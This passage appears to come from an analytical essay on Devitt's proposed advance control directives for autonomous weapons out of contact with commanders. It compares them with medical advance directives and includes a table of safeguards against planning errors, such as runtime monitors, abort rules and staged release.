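Under Devitt's proposal, the commander, lawyers, engineers and operational experts would first work through many situations in simulation. They could slow a cyberattack that normally takes milliseconds, or compress weeks of an undersea voyage into a few hours. The resulting directive would describe the machine, the conditions it can handle, its permitted missions, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also specify who is responsible for which functions, what safety procedures apply and which records to keep. During the mission,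 the machine would compare its surroundings with the situations in the directive and act within the agreed limits. It would report to the commander when contact returned.

The preparation proposed in Devitt's chapter could help most with false assumptions and missing contingencies, since the experts would have to discuss them explicitly. It could also make it easier to identify who accepted a risk. But it would take a lot of expert time, and the chapter does not include a trial of a military directive.

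Devitt acknowledges that the medical evidence gives reasons for caution. *Advance directives among cognitively impaired persons who had an amyloid PET scan* cites a review of 80 earlier reviews, covering 1,660 studies, that found limited, low-quality evidence that planning care in advance improves outcomes. Results were better for people with dementia, including fewer hospital admissions.

One difficulty is that people change their minds. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Studies with more frequent interviews found more change, so one or two interviews may make people look more consistent than they are. Some wishes are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following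 acute illness* found that 61 percent of frail older people rated the importance of extending life consistently, compared with at least 80 percent for each of five other aims, such as being comfortable.

People also predict later circumstances poorly. *Decision-making strategies* cites a study in which people rated quality of life from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). People who were not on dialysis predicted they would rate life on it at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated theirs at 0.56. The gap narrows when researchers ask people to think about how they might adapt. This gives some support to Devitt's use of simulation, because imagining the later situation in more detail seems to improve the forecast.

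The comparison with war is loose, because a patient predicts personal feelings while a planner predicts where soldiers and civilians will be. Devitt notes that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind about the agreement. But a commander might change theirs, for instance after a ceasefire, and the machine would keep following the old instructions.

The larger difference is that people are usually available to interpret a medical directive. If the patient's situation is unexpected, relatives and doctors can consider what the patient would have wanted. Murali and colleagues recommend relying less on recorded preferences and more on preparing families to make decisions when they arise. Nobody can interpret a directive for a weapon that is out of contact, so the directive needs to include a safe response to situations that nobody described.

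### Which safeguard catches which error?

The table assumes that people use each safeguard properly. A "yes" means that the safeguard can often, but not always, catch that class of planning error.

| Safeguard | Wrong data | Wrong parameter | Badly specified goal | False assumption | Missing contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent source | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | If someone can check the assumption | No |
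| Expiry dates | If the data are old | No | No | If the assumption has a date | No |
| Range checks | If the value is impossible | If the value is outside the range | No | No | No |
| Formal verification | If the data conflict with a rule | If a rule covers it | If a rule excludes the wrong objects | No | If a rule requires a fallback |
| Simulation | If the simulator has better data | Often | If testers include the wrong objects | If testers vary the assumption | If testers include the event |
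| Limits on time, area and target type | Reduce harm | Reduce harm | Reduce harm | Reduce harm | Reduce harm |
| Runtime monitors and abort rules | If the vehicle has independent data | If the effect breaks a rule | If a rule protects the wrong objects | If sensors can test the assumption | If a general rule covers the event |
| Contact windows | If people have found the error | If people have found the error | If people have found the error | If people have new information | If people can send instructions |
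| Staged release | If vehicles share the data | If vehicles share the parameter | If the first vehicle selects a wrong object | If the first vehicle meets the changed conditions | If the event occurs on the first mission |
| Records and near-miss investigations | Next mission only | Next mission only | Next mission only | Next mission only | Next mission only |
| Advance control directive | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | If experts discuss it | If experts think of it |
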